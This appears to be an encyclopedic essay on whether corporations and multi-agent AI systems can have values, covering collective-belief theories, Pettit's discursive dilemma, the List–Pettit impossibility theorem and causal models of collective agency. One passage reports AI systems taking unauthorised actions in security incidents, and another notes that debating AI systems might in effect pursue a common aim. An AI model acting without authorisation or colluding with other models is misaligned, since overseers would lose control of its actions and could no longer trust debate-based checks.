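# Whether institutions and multi-agent systems can have values of their own

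## What it would mean for a group to have values of its own

People often attribute values to organisations. They say that a bank is greedy, that a newspaper cares about accuracy or that the Roman Catholic Church opposes birth control, and they use such statements to predict what an organisation will do and to praise or blame it. These statements are a topic in collective intentionality, the study of whether and how groups can have beliefs, aims and intentions. Philosophers disagree about what the statements mean and whether any of them is literally true.

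"ACME cares about the environment" is a statement of this kind. ACME is an imaginary corporation from Hess's *The free will of corporations* (2014). *A Theory of Collective Virtue* (Baddorf and McKay, 2024) uses it to argue that a company can have a character that its employees lack. The statement about ACME can be false in four different ways.

The claim that ACME cares about rivers is false if ACME is not an agent that can care. "ACME" may be only a convenient name for a few thousand employees, shareholders and contracts. If so, some of those people may care about rivers, but the company is no more capable of it than the group of pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives that group as an example of a collection that is plainly not an agent.

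ACME can also fail to care about the environment even though all its employees do. In Hess's story, the company decides to produce steel additives, and one employee asks three departments for proposals. A colleague picks one and trims its cost. Others then adjust it to improve materials handling, efficiency and worker safety, to use chemicals that are available nationally, and to cut the cost again. Each change is sensible for its own purpose, but the finished production line pollutes a local river. Baddorf and McKay conclude that ACME is careless, because its way of making decisions takes environmental effects into account only when they are obvious. They argue that ACME would have been careless even if a different last step had happened to prevent the discharge, just as most careless drivers do not crash on any given trip.

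Suppose instead that ACME publishes an environmental policy, prints a photograph of the river on its annual report and goes on approving production lines exactly as before. The river is then a performed value, which is one that an organisation professes or displays but that does not guide its decisions. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who wrote the policy may sincerely mean it but have no say over production.

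Finally, ACME may keep the river clean for years only because an inspector takes samples every month and the fine would cost more than the filter. This is enforced behaviour, conduct that fits a value but results from sanctions, surveillance or constraints. Some critics suspect that everything a corporation does is of this sort. Hess describes their worry as being that corporations are puppets controlled by external forces, and argues that the actions of corporations that qualify as agents come from within. Even if the critics were right, that would not settle much about ACME, because a firm that filters its waste only under inspection would still differ from one that filters it when nobody is checking.

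Constraints inside the company are harder to classify. Baddorf and McKay imagine a reversed ACME, where most employees care nothing for the environment but carefully follow a company policy of finding and correcting environmental problems. They count this company as virtuous. If the employees follow the policy only because they would otherwise lose their jobs, ACME itself is enforcing their conduct. The policy is part of ACME's decision structure, which is the roles, procedures and policies through which an organisation turns its members' inputs into its own decisions. It remains in dispute whether the rule compels ACME to behave as if it cared, or whether following such rules is what caring is for a company.

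### Values, goals and character

A value is a stable disposition to give some consideration weight in decisions, even when that requires a sacrifice. If ACME values the river, it gives weight to the river's condition when choosing a chemical or a site, even if the clean option is expensive. It need not always choose the clean option, just as a person can value honesty and tell the occasional lie. Baddorf and McKay allow groups this latitude. They ask only that a group's dispositions be "reasonably broad and stable", meaning that they tend to last and show across a suitable range of circumstances, rather than appearing in one situation and vanishing in a similar one. How broad and stable a disposition must be depends on the trait, and they admit that the threshold is almost always hard to find.

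A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks particular options, as when ACME prefers one solvent to another, and it may rest only on price. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about, and unlike a value, it can be completed. ACME might set out to halve its discharge within five years, succeed, and then lose interest in the river. A norm is a rule about what people in a certain position ought to do, together with a general expectation that they will do it. ACME may have a norm that an engineer signs off every new production line, and the engineers may sign without inspecting the line. Organisations rely on norms to apply their values in daily work, but a company can have this norm and still give the river no weight.

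Character is broader than all of these. It is the set of an agent's stable dispositions to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, including traits that nobody intended. List recalls the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, and one commentator described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Sloppiness is a character trait but hardly a value, since the company gave safety too little weight rather than prizing disorder. After long legal proceedings, nobody was found responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, which is one practical reason to ask whether a company can itself be at fault.

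A group can also have a value that is not a good one. Baddorf and McKay use Enron as an example of a greedy company. People who say that its greed ruined its investors imply that Enron had a value, because they think it gave money far too much weight in its decisions. ACME's fault is different, since it gave no weight to something that deserved some. Bad behavior therefore does not by itself show that a company has no values, and a critic who wants to call its values fake needs more specific evidence.

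The definition describes a value by how it affects decisions, so it leaves open whether caring also requires feeling, as some philosophers think.

### Whether the members' values add up to the group's

On the simplest account of group values, the summative account, a group has a trait or attitude just because all or most of its members have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes the view to Anthony Quinton and gives the basic formula for belief: a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. Applied to values, the formula makes ACME an environmentalist company whenever most people at ACME are environmentalists.

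In *Modelling collective belief*, Gilbert (1987) argued that when people say a group believes something, they don't mean that most of its members believe it. In one of her counterexamples, every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of how colleagues and students would react. Few would say that the department holds this view. A defender of the majority account can add that the members must also have common knowledge that most of them hold the belief. Gilbert replies with a company whose dress code committee and telephone system committee have exactly the same members. All of them think spandex unsuitable for the office, and all know that the others think so. The amended account therefore attributes this view to both committees, but only the dress code committee could plausibly hold it.

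In those cases, the members agree but the group holds no view. The opposite also happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes politicians who privately see no reason to ban an abortion procedure but vote for the ban because their constituents demand it. Judging by the vote, the group favours a ban that none of its members favours. Baddorf and McKay cite Reza Lahroodi's case about a character trait, in which social pressure makes a church committee closed-minded as a body, though its members are open-minded individually.

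All of this rests on intuitions about what one would naturally say, and not everyone shares them. J. Angelo Corlett has criticised examples like Gilbert's and defended the simple formula. But the summative account has a problem with values that doesn't depend on usage. A group's values have to show in its decisions, and its members' convictions may not affect those decisions. Baddorf and McKay describe a quilting group that sells its quilts and gives the money to charities for the most disadvantaged. Every quilter is compassionate, and they all press the committee that picks the charities to choose accordingly. But the same quilters could have been just as compassionate and expressed it only outside the group. So even when a group and its members share a value, something has to connect the two, and counting the members who hold the value doesn't capture that connection.

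Non-summative accounts are attempts to explain this connection. Gilbert proposed that a group believes what its members jointly accept, whatever each of them thinks in private. Philosophers have since built accounts of group virtue on her related idea of joint commitment, which several people make together and none of them can cancel alone. *Group Belief* (Shokri, 2025) relies more on what the members themselves think. It holds that a group believes something when a sufficient majority of its members believe that it is true given considerations specific to the group, and also believe that most of the others think so. This would account for the two committees, as long as the considerations specific to the one on telephones have no bearing on spandex.

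A non-summative account need not involve a group mind. John Searle holds that an intention of the form "we intend to do this" cannot be reduced to any set of "I intend to do this" intentions, but he places every "we" intention in the brain of an individual person. One can accept that ACME's values are more than a tally of its members' values and still deny that ACME is an agent.

### The main positions

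Realists hold that some groups are agents. Peter French based corporate agency on what he called the internal decision structure, which consists of a corporation's organisational chart and its rules for making decisions. According to Fourie's summary of the argument in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), this structure subordinates and combines the intentions and acts of individual people into a decision of the corporation. List, who developed his theory with Philip Pettit, holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. He argues that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions and that social science cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. A group that meets these conditions does not necessarily have values, since a firm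 that chases one quarterly target after another always has goals but may have nothing more lasting.

Baddorf and McKay doubt that groups strictly speaking have beliefs or desires, because they think groups have no minds. But they think a group can still have lasting dispositions that imitate a person's virtues and vices, both in the role they play and in what they are directed at, closely enough that they count as real virtues or vices. Sean Cordell would rather drop the word "virtue" and speak of desirable structural features.

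Others treat talk of group attitudes as a useful fiction. They take "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low" to be a metaphor that is, strictly speaking, false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two main objections. The first is that people hold tobacco companies responsible in earnest, which seems to presuppose that the companies literally intended something. The second is that ascribing attitudes to groups predicts their behaviour surprisingly well. Neither objection is decisive, because a court can treat a company as if it had intentions without deciding whether it has them, and, as the encyclopedia concedes, false theories sometimes explain a good deal.

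Manuel Velasquez defends individualism, the position that only the members of a group really intend and act. He argues that a corporation carries out and shapes its members' intentions but originates nothing. On his view, persons have intentionality in their own right because each has a conscious mind, while groups have it only "as if", either by analogy or because a legal system declares that they are to be treated that way. David Rönnegard and Kirk Ludwig also reject the idea that corporations are responsible agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Max Weber had already argued that groups cannot think as groups or form the intentions that actions require.

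The choice between realism and individualism matters less for ACME than the heated debate suggests. A realist can answer the doubt that there is nobody there to hold values, but still has to find out whether the environmental policy guides any decision and whether the filter would stay on without the inspector. An individualist can ask the same two questions about the managers and the procedures they follow. But the individualist cannot easily accept the verdict on Hess's original case, where the employees are all conscientious and the fault is supposed to lie with the company.

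### Why the question arises for groups of AI agents

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that act on one another or on a shared task. Today the agents are mostly language models (programs trained to produce text) with tools for searching, writing code or sending messages. List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and their organisation in place of electronic hardware. If agency can run on either, a standing system of AI agents is an obvious candidate for a group agent. But List notes that computer scientists who study such systems mostly look at how the agents interact, and less at whether the system as a whole becomes an agent. PhilEvents' workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* adds the possibility of mixed groups in which AI systems are members.

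The question is also practical. Fourie observes that after recent security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported, nobody attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to any particular agent, whether the company as a collective or the developers who had set up the tests.

AI groups differ sharply from firms in that their builders can choose or train the members as well as write the rules that connect them. A company's founders write its rules, but they hire people whose values come from elsewhere. All four doubts about ACME also apply to AI groups. There may be only a set of programs and no further agent. Each model may be careful by itself while the chain of them is careless, and Hess's sequence of small, sensible revisions could describe, almost word for word, a line of language models that edit one another's plans. The instructions may state a value that never affects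 the output, or a filter may block the forbidden outputs while everything behind it stays the same.

The doubt about enforcement is harder to state for multi-agent AI systems, because designers put everything in place, including the members' dispositions. If being designed by others were enough to make conduct enforced, no AI system could have a value, alone or in a group. List's comparison with parents is a reason not to draw that conclusion so quickly, since parents do a great deal to shape their children, who still grow up to be separate agents.

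## How a group reaches judgements its members do not share

Gilbert's two committees count against the summative account only for readers who share her sense of what people would naturally say. Philip Pettit reached a similar conclusion by counting votes. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a company whose employees own it and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They will buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and each of them can bear the loss of pay. After some discussion, three worker-owners hold these views:

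| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the cost bearable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Each worker reasons sensibly. A doubts the device, B doubts the danger, and C thinks the loss too great, so all three are against buying the device. Yet each reason for buying it has the support of two of the three workers.

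If the workers vote only on the purchase, they reject it unanimously. But if the chair takes a show of hands on each of the three questions and lets the answers settle the matter, the group decides to buy the device. The chair can then truthfully announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise, even though no member yet intends to. The members will form intentions to hand over the money only afterwards, because of the group's decision. Pettit concludes that the group's intention is not made up of its members' intentions.

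The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found the same pattern in courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract and another only the breach. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on each point separately, because two judges accept each one. The pattern also appears when either of two grounds would be enough. If one judge thinks a trial used inadmissible evidence, another thinks the police forced a confession and the third thinks neither, two judges favour a retrial although a majority rejects each ground.

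Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise for any group that decides by giving reasons. It occurs when each premise has majority support but no majority accepts all of them. In the contract case only one judge accepts both premises, and in the workshop case nobody accepts all three.

### What each way of voting does over time

Voting on the purchase looks like the obvious choice, since a rule that makes three people pay for something none of them wants seems perverse. Voting on the premises also gives people a reason to misreport their views. A could stop the purchase by pretending to think the danger is slight, and B and C could each do something similar. A group that votes only on the purchase is not being inconsistent, because it has taken no view about the danger. Many groups agree on what to do even though their members have quite different reasons.

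The difficulty appears as decisions accumulate. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more elsewhere. One member wants no tax rise, more for defence and cuts elsewhere. Another wants no tax rise, less for defence and more elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is coherent, but if the party decides each question by a fresh majority vote, it promises to spend more on everything without raising taxes. That is incoherent unless the party means to borrow, and none of its members supports it. The worker-owners would face the same problem if they had settled the danger, the device and the cost at three earlier meetings, because a vote against the purchase would then contradict their recorded decisions.

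The party could instead let its March and June decisions settle the September question. This is the vote on premises, spread over several months, and it keeps the party consistent by overriding the majority in September. The party could also reverse its earlier decision on taxes or defence. Pettit accepts that a group may do this occasionally, but thinks nobody could take a group seriously if it revised its earlier commitments whenever they became inconvenient.

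Pettit argues that a group with a purpose has to make judgements about how to pursue it. Those judgements go on record, and eventually they bear on a new question. Actions based on conflicting judgements cannot all advance the same purpose, and a group that is seen to tolerate the conflict loses influence over its members and the respect of outsiders. So the group will come under pressure to make its own judgements consistent, rather than leaving consistency to each member. Pettit calls this collectivising reason. He contrasts such a group with the general public, which never undertook to be consistent. If a poll finds that the public wants lower taxes and more spending, nobody can blame it for contradicting itself.

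The argument is convincing for a court that publishes its reasons. Pettit is perhaps too hopeful about political parties. He expects a party that contradicts itself to become a laughing-stock, though he admits that groups sometimes live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly.

### Why no even-handed voting rule avoids the dilemma

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that neither majority voting nor any other rule that meets certain conditions can always turn members' judgements into group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgements are complete if they include either each claim or its negation, consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include everything that follows from them. The proof concerns a group of two or more people who must judge two separate claims, P and Q, as well as the claim that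 both are true and the denial of that claim. Each member's own judgements have all three properties.

They set three conditions for the rule. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of views that such members might hold. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if two members swap opinions. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on each claim to depend only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. No rule meets all three conditions and always produces complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.

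A group of three is enough to show why. The first member accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. The second and third also accept "not both P and Q", so each of the three claims has two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, including "not both P and Q", completeness requires it to accept that P and Q are both true, which implies P, a claim it has rejected.

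To extend the proof to a larger group with an odd number of members, we add people in pairs, with one person in each pair accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither. The three counts stay equal, so the same contradiction follows. In a group with an even number of members, half can accept "both P and Q" while the other half deny it. The group must then accept both the claim and its denial, or neither. Since the proof does not assume majority voting, it also rules out a two-thirds rule and a requirement of unanimity.

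Real organisations avoid the theorem's impossible result by dropping one of its conditions. List and Pettit suggest that many companies drop anonymity by giving directors the authority to keep the company's judgements coherent whatever the members think, subject to appeal or a shareholder revolt. A court or promotions committee drops systematicity if it votes on its criteria and derives the outcome from those votes, because it then treats the criteria differently from the conclusion. Pettit thinks groups with a purpose generally proceed this way. He and List argue from familiar practices rather than a survey, so it remains uncertain how common each arrangement is.

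Giving up systematicity also requires the members to agree on which questions come first, and logic does not determine the order. The workers could start from their unanimous refusal to buy the device and conclude that, as a group, they do not find the cost bearable after all.

A group can relax universal domain by talking until its members could be placed in a single row that, for every claim, has everyone who accepts it on one side and everyone who rejects it on the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then produces no contradictions, and the group adopts all the views of the person in the middle. A group can instead give up completeness and accept only claims supported by a large enough supermajority. With k claims, any threshold above (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions. The workers have four claims, so each claim would need more than three quarters of the votes, which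 in a group of three means everyone. They would decline the device and hold no collective view on the danger, the device or the cost.

These solutions differ in how well they support the claim that groups have minds of their own. If one director decides everything, or the group adopts the views of the member in the middle, then one member shares all of the group's judgements. Ranking some questions above others is the main way a group comes to hold judgements that most of its members reject. Pettit's argument therefore applies best to courts, committees and organisations that follow written criteria, and hardly at all to a firm whose founder decides everything.

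### French's decision structure and Gilbert's joint commitment

Peter French's account of corporate decisions, first published in 1979, also covers the founder's firm because it does not depend on votes. French describes an internal decision structure with a chart that sets how much authority each post has, and rules that let people recognise that a decision was the corporation's and was made for corporate reasons.

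Staff in various posts at ACME propose a polluting production line, revise the proposal and pass it upwards. Each has private motives, and the manager who finally approves it may only want to please her boss. But if she holds the right post, follows the procedure and acts within company policy, her signature can also be described as ACME's decision to build the line. Fourie explains that the decision structure makes this second description possible. Under that description, the reason for the decision is ACME's interest in selling steel additives, whatever the manager's own motive.

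French thought a corporation's views need not match anyone's private opinion. He argued that a corporation does not speak for its employees or shareholders, and that what it expresses has no necessary connection with what they believe or want. He disagreed with Justice Antonin Scalia of the United States Supreme Court, who wrote in *Citizens United*, a case on corporate political speech, that such speech is the speech of many individuals who have let the leadership speak for them.

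One criticism of French is that a company's official structure does not reflect how it actually makes decisions. This seems true of many organization charts, but the criticism is weaker if "structure" means the roles and rules that people in the company really follow. On that reading, though, an outsider cannot learn what ACME has decided, or why, just by reading its manual.

According to a review of Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that people become jointly committed to a goal when each expresses readiness to be committed with the others to pursue it "as a body", and this is common knowledge among them. The journal's review of her *A Theory of Political Obligation* adds that they can express this readiness without words, through an action or a series of actions over time, if the context makes clear what the actions mean.

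Suppose A tells the other workers, "Let's take it that the wiring is dangerous", and B and C nod. Once all three have openly shown that they are ready to commit, they all become committed at the same time. B may still privately think the danger is slight, but if he tells a customer that the workshop considers its wiring safe, A and C can rebuke him for going back on what they settled together. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) also uses this commitment to explain why people who act together have obligations to one another and why none of them can properly leave early without the others' agreement.

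She applies the idea to belief as well. Townsend quotes her definition in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*: the members of a population collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body. The commitment is to what the three hold together, so B need not personally believe that the wiring is dangerous. He fulfils the commitment by speaking and acting as if it were when he represents the workshop. This is the natural answer to a sceptic who objects that people can undertake to act but cannot make themselves believe.

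A more serious weakness, as Pettit points out, is that such shared understandings do not make a group consistent. The party members could openly agree that the party believes whatever a majority votes for on the day, and still end up with the impossible budget. But Pettit does not explain how a group comes to have a purpose in the first place, which is where Gilbert's account is strongest. He supposes that an analysis in terms of conventions and common knowledge will explain it. The two theories can therefore be combined, since members could jointly commit themselves to a purpose and to a procedure that keeps their judgements about it consistent.

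### The case that only persons judge

Velasquez, who wrote *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), would find no agent in the workshop except the three people. A, B and C have beliefs about wiring and money, one of them counts hands, and one eventually telephones the supplier. On his view, the group's "intention" to give up the rise is at most something that people treat as an intention. David Rönnegard likewise holds that corporations lack the mental states that agency requires.

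The individualist can also explain why the result surprises everyone. Three friends who score restaurants and go to the one with the highest average may eat somewhere that was nobody's first choice, but no one infers that anyone besides the three of them chose it. Likewise, the workers' decision comes from their nine answers to three questions and a rule they adopted themselves. Kirk Ludwig argues that there is no theoretical reason to suppose any entity exists beyond the individual members. Pettit accepts a premise that supports this argument, namely that copying all the members' judgements and their willingness to follow the procedure would also copy all the group's judgements.

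A group's autonomy is also in question, because people wrote its rules and can rewrite them. Salviato argues in a doctoral thesis that a corporation lacks the autonomy of a moral agent, and instead holds individuals responsible, some for direct involvement in wrongdoing and others for their part in the corporate structure. Pettit also concedes that when someone's own priorities conflict with a group's, it is always up to that person whether to act for the group.

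A person can tell us what she intends without our knowing what caused the intention. Flanagan (2018) thinks a group cannot give such testimony, so we can identify its intention only through whatever determines it. In the workshop, this means there is no fact about what the group thinks of the device until someone has said which procedure counts.

Other critics doubt that the debate is useful. John Hasnas would set aside the question of what a moral agent is and examine the practical consequences of holding corporations responsible. His main concern is whether this would justify punishing them as collective entities, which he opposes. In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) grants for the sake of argument that groups can have minds but denies that a large corporation has one.

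Strudler's main example is Volkswagen, where engineers under management's direction built devices that made diesel cars look cleaner during emissions tests than they were on the road. Most employees, such as those fitting windscreens or serving lunch, knew nothing about it. He compares them to the captive crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. If the pirates agree to turn south while the crew scrub the deck, only the pirates turn the ship. Strudler also argues that if "Volkswagen" means just the managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them.

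### How far the replies succeed

Pettit answers Velasquez with functionalism, the view that a state counts as a judgement or an intention because of what it does. On this view, a group that updates its judgements when the evidence changes, and acts on them in pursuit of its purpose, does what an agent does, and brain tissue is not inherently mental either. Pettit does not claim that such groups have perception, memory or sentience, and calls them persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". Anyone who thinks that judging requires a conscious mind will not be persuaded, but that disagreement is about minds in general rather than groups.

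The reply to Ludwig is that a thing can depend entirely on its parts and still be worth describing in its own right. Someone who knew only what each worker thought of the purchase would wrongly predict that they would not buy the device. This is a good argument against the summative account but a weaker one against individualism, because an individualist who knows the workers' views on the premises, and the rule they follow, will predict the purchase correctly. In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that the relation between members and group is in practice so complex that we have little chance of following it person by person. That is plausible for a government department with thousands of staff, but an individualist can accept it as a reason to talk about group agents for convenience.

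Pettit can argue that the group is autonomous because it forms its judgements through its own procedure, without anyone directing it from outside. No worker can cancel the decision alone, and a decision made last year may now bind people who would vote against it. But all the members together could still abolish the procedure. The group is therefore much more independent of each member than of all of them together, and for most purposes independence from each member is what matters.

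Flanagan's point is harder to avoid, though Pettit (2023) includes authorising and constructing a voice among the five elements of group agency. A spokesperson who announces the group's intention offers a kind of testimony, but one must already know who has the authority to speak, which again depends on the group's rules.

Pettit argues against Strudler that members can endorse a decision without voting on it, by accepting the leaders' authority when they could leave or protest. Strudler answers that a Volkswagen electrician commits herself only to following orders about wiring. He seems right that she had no part in the fraud. His claim that blaming the company adds nothing is less persuasive when applied to values. If all of Volkswagen's managers left and their successors, working under the same targets and reporting rules, still put sales before clean air, the company would have a lasting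 disposition that the former managers' character could not explain.

### From judgements to values

The workshop example shows less about values than it first appears to, because the workers agree about what matters. They all accept that a serious danger justifies a bearable sacrifice if the remedy works. They disagree about whether the wiring is a serious danger, whether the device would work and whether each of them can bear the loss of pay. The group applies the standard its members share and still reaches a conclusion that they reject.

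The same thing could happen to the standard itself. Suppose the workers agree that safety should come before pay if life matters more than comfort and the pay buys only comfort. A accepts only that life matters more, B accepts only that the pay buys nothing but comfort, and C accepts both. Each premise wins a majority vote, which commits the workshop to putting safety first, although two of the three reject that conclusion. The theorem covers any claims that people can accept or reject, including claims about what is valuable.

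But a group can judge safety to be important without valuing it. The workers might pass their resolution and then spend nothing more on safety. Valuing something also means giving it a certain amount of weight, whereas in Pettit's theory a group either makes a judgement or does not. A company can build weights into its procedures, such as a rule that a larger risk must be justified by a larger saving. Such a rule belongs to what French calls the decision structure, and the voting paradox does not explain where the rule comes from or whether anyone follows it.

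Consistency over time brings a group closer to having a value. If the workers follow last year's judgement about safety in this year's case, even though most of them would now prefer the money, the group has a lasting disposition that it acts on even when doing so costs money. But Pettit explains the pressure to be consistent partly by the group's need to keep its members and its standing with outsiders. A group that follows its past judgements about safety only to avoid looking ridiculous may value its reputation more than safety.

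## When a group can be modelled as one agent with one aim

A supplier or regulator who deals with ACME rarely sees the votes, signatures and shared commitments behind its decisions, and has to infer the company's aims from what it does. Some philosophers think that if such inferences succeed reliably, the company really has the beliefs and aims the outsider attributes to it.

### The intentional stance

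Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume the thing will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

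Dennett claimed that anything really has beliefs and desires if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He answers the obvious objection that this would include a lectern by pointing out that the strategy tells us nothing new about it. We can correctly predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but we already knew that it would not move and chose those beliefs and desires to fit.

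Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict a stockbroker's every movement without attributing any beliefs to him. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern, because many different movements, by different people, could have placed the same order for 500 shares with the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we are free to choose whether to adopt it.

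Tollefsen argues in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002) that certain groups are literally agents with beliefs and intentions. In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), she uses Ford as an example. If Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that fewer people buy them when petrol is expensive, it will discount them when petrol prices rise. One can predict this without knowing who runs Ford. Tollefsen adds in *Interpreting Organizations* that an agent must deliberate from a rational point of view, which carries authority and responsibility. She thinks organisations have such a point of view. A crowd leaving a stadium presumably does not, even if its movements are predictable.

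An individualist can accept the prediction but deny that it is about Ford itself. We can predict that a bus will stop when someone at the roadside holds out an arm, but only because the driver will see the arm. Likewise, Ford's executives know about petrol prices, and once we have predicted what they will do, attributing a belief to Ford itself seems to add nothing. Successors in the same posts would probably make the same choice, as with Volkswagen's managers, but the individualist can still attribute that to the incentives that come with the posts rather than to an aim of Ford's.

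Other critics accept that groups are agents but think outward conduct alone is not enough to interpret them. Fabian Corver, in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that an interpreter cannot treat an organisation as a black box and has to look at the people inside it. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, considers separate groups that share all their members at all times, where the members know what each group has decided. He argues that functionalism can accommodate such groups but Tollefsen's kind of theory cannot. Gilbert's committees on dress and telephones illustrate the difficulty. If the same people sit on both committees and ban spandex, their later behaviour may not reveal which committee imposed the ban. The minutes would, but an interpreter who reads them is no longer judging the group only from outside.

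In her review of Tollefsen's 2015 book *Groups as Agents*, Ritchie points out that ordinary interpreters make mistakes and disagree. Whether Ford believes that it should cut its prices ought not to depend on which interpreter we ask, so she suggests that the theory needs an idealised one.

### One decision-maker in place of many

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, compare two models of a group rather than relying on an interpreter's judgement. One model includes every member as a separate decision-maker, and the other replaces them with a single rational decision-maker. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how the group's behaviour changes under interventions, such as changes to what the members want or what their actions lead to.

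The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a rule, such as a policy for a decision or a set of probabilities for a chance event. An intervention changes one of these rules, for instance by making ACME's filter less effective, and the model then shows which policies change in response.

A utility function, U, gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the agent prefers it. A rationality relation, R, specifies which policies a rational agent with that utility function could adopt in a context, c, which consists of all the other rules in the game. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, under which R(c) contains the policies with the highest expected utility in c. A decision-maker is an agent with utility U if its policy belongs to R(c) in every context, including those that never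 arise. For example, ACME's purchasing department is an agent that aims at clean water only if it buys the cleanest solvent and would switch if another became cleaner.

The last ingredient is abstraction, which connects the detailed model, M, to the simpler one, M*. It needs two translations. One, written τ, turns outcomes in M into outcomes in M*, and the other, ω, does the same for interventions. M* is a valid abstraction of M if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

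τ(outcome of y in M) = outcome of ω(y) in M*.

For a group to be modelled as one agent, two methods must give the same answer. We can intervene on the members, see what happens and summarise the result, or we can summarise the intervention first and work out how a single agent would respond. Where chance affects the outcome, the two methods must give the same probabilities.

### An aim that no member has

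The clearest example is an actor–critic system in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither part maximises the reward itself. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, whether or not the reward arrives. The critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are, so a small reward doesn't lower it if the critic predicted a small one.

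Suppose the first of two actions brings a reward 30 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The critic's best predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, so the actor chooses the second. If someone changes the environment so that the second action brings a reward only 20 per cent of the time, the critic lowers its prediction to 0.2 and the actor switches to the first. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the probabilities in their one-step version of the system, so the pair counts as one agent that maximises reward.

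Kenton and colleagues had proposed the single-agent picture in 2023 without arguing for it. The picture matters because a standard method for finding incentives in such diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world. The pair does have one, since the reward depends on that state. Someone who checked the aim of each part separately would therefore miss the aim of the whole system. But the proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, and a poorly trained critic could lead the actor away from the reward.

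Members who share an aim may still fail to form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two decision-makers with the same utility function, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. The payoff is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. Two departments at ACME might face this choice between an old filter and a better new one if the filters work only when both departments install the same kind. If both have the old filter, neither can improve matters by switching alone, so each is already making its best response to the other. A single agent in charge of both departments would have installed the new filter, so the departments' shared concern for the river does not make them one agent under best response. But if each department assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both will install the new filter, and the pair counts as one agent.

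Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, a group is an agent in at most a trivial sense if no member would change its policy in response to changes elsewhere. One condition is that the simpler model must not merge circumstances to which the members react differently. The result would rule out an office where every clerk follows the manual regardless of the consequences, but it might not if we included the people who revise the manual. It might also help to check AI systems that debate each other so that people can judge their claims, since the arrangement could fail if the debaters in effect pursued a common aim.

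### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The actor and critic match a single agent exactly. To show how one might measure a looser fit, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country has to choose a level of pollution. A citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. A citizen therefore benefits from some domestic pollution but loses from too much of it, and from the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary from person to person. The interventions lower a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

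The simpler model has five players, one for each country, with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sample interventions to map changes in the citizens' preferences to changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would have resulted without any intervention, or their average where the outcome depended on chance. The errors below are average gaps between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries.

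| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
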